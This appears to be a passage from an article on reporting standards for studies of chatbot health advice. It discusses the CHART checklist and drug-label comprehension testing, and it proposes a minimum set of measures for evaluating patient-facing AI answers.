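Many researchers now follow the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a checklist from *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025). An international group developed its 12 items after reviewing 137 early studies, fewer than 40% of which reported basics such as the date of the search or the number of prompts. The items include the model version, the prompts and how evaluators judged the answers. According to the mpox study, CHART also calls for reporting potentially harmful responses. CHART makes studies easier to interpret and repeat,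 but it only sets standards for reporting, so a study can follow it without testing any patients.

Medicines regulation offers a model for tests with lay readers. The US Food and Drug Administration has guidance on label comprehension studies for nonprescription drugs, in which consumers read a proposed label and answer questions about how they would use the product. European Union law requires the leaflet in a medicine's box to reflect consultations with patients. A chatbot's answer about paracetamol serves much the same purpose as the leaflet, although these rules apply to drug information and not to chatbots in general.

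### A minimum set of measures

An evaluation of patient-facing answers should publish at least the following. The first four don't require lay participants, so even a small research group could manage them.

1. The claim-level and response-level error rates, with the average number of claims and words per answer.
2. The share of answers with a severe error and, separately, the share with a severe omission. Clinicians should rate the severity, and wrong advice about urgency should count in both directions.
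3. The raw benchmark score next to any length-adjusted score.
4. If an LLM judge marks the answers, how often it catches planted errors and omissions and how often it flags correct answers, for short and long answers separately.
5. The share of lay readers who can state the most important fact and choose a safe action after reading the answer.
6. Lay readers' acceptance of correct and wrong advice, in short and long versions.
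7. For developers, the same results before and after preference training.
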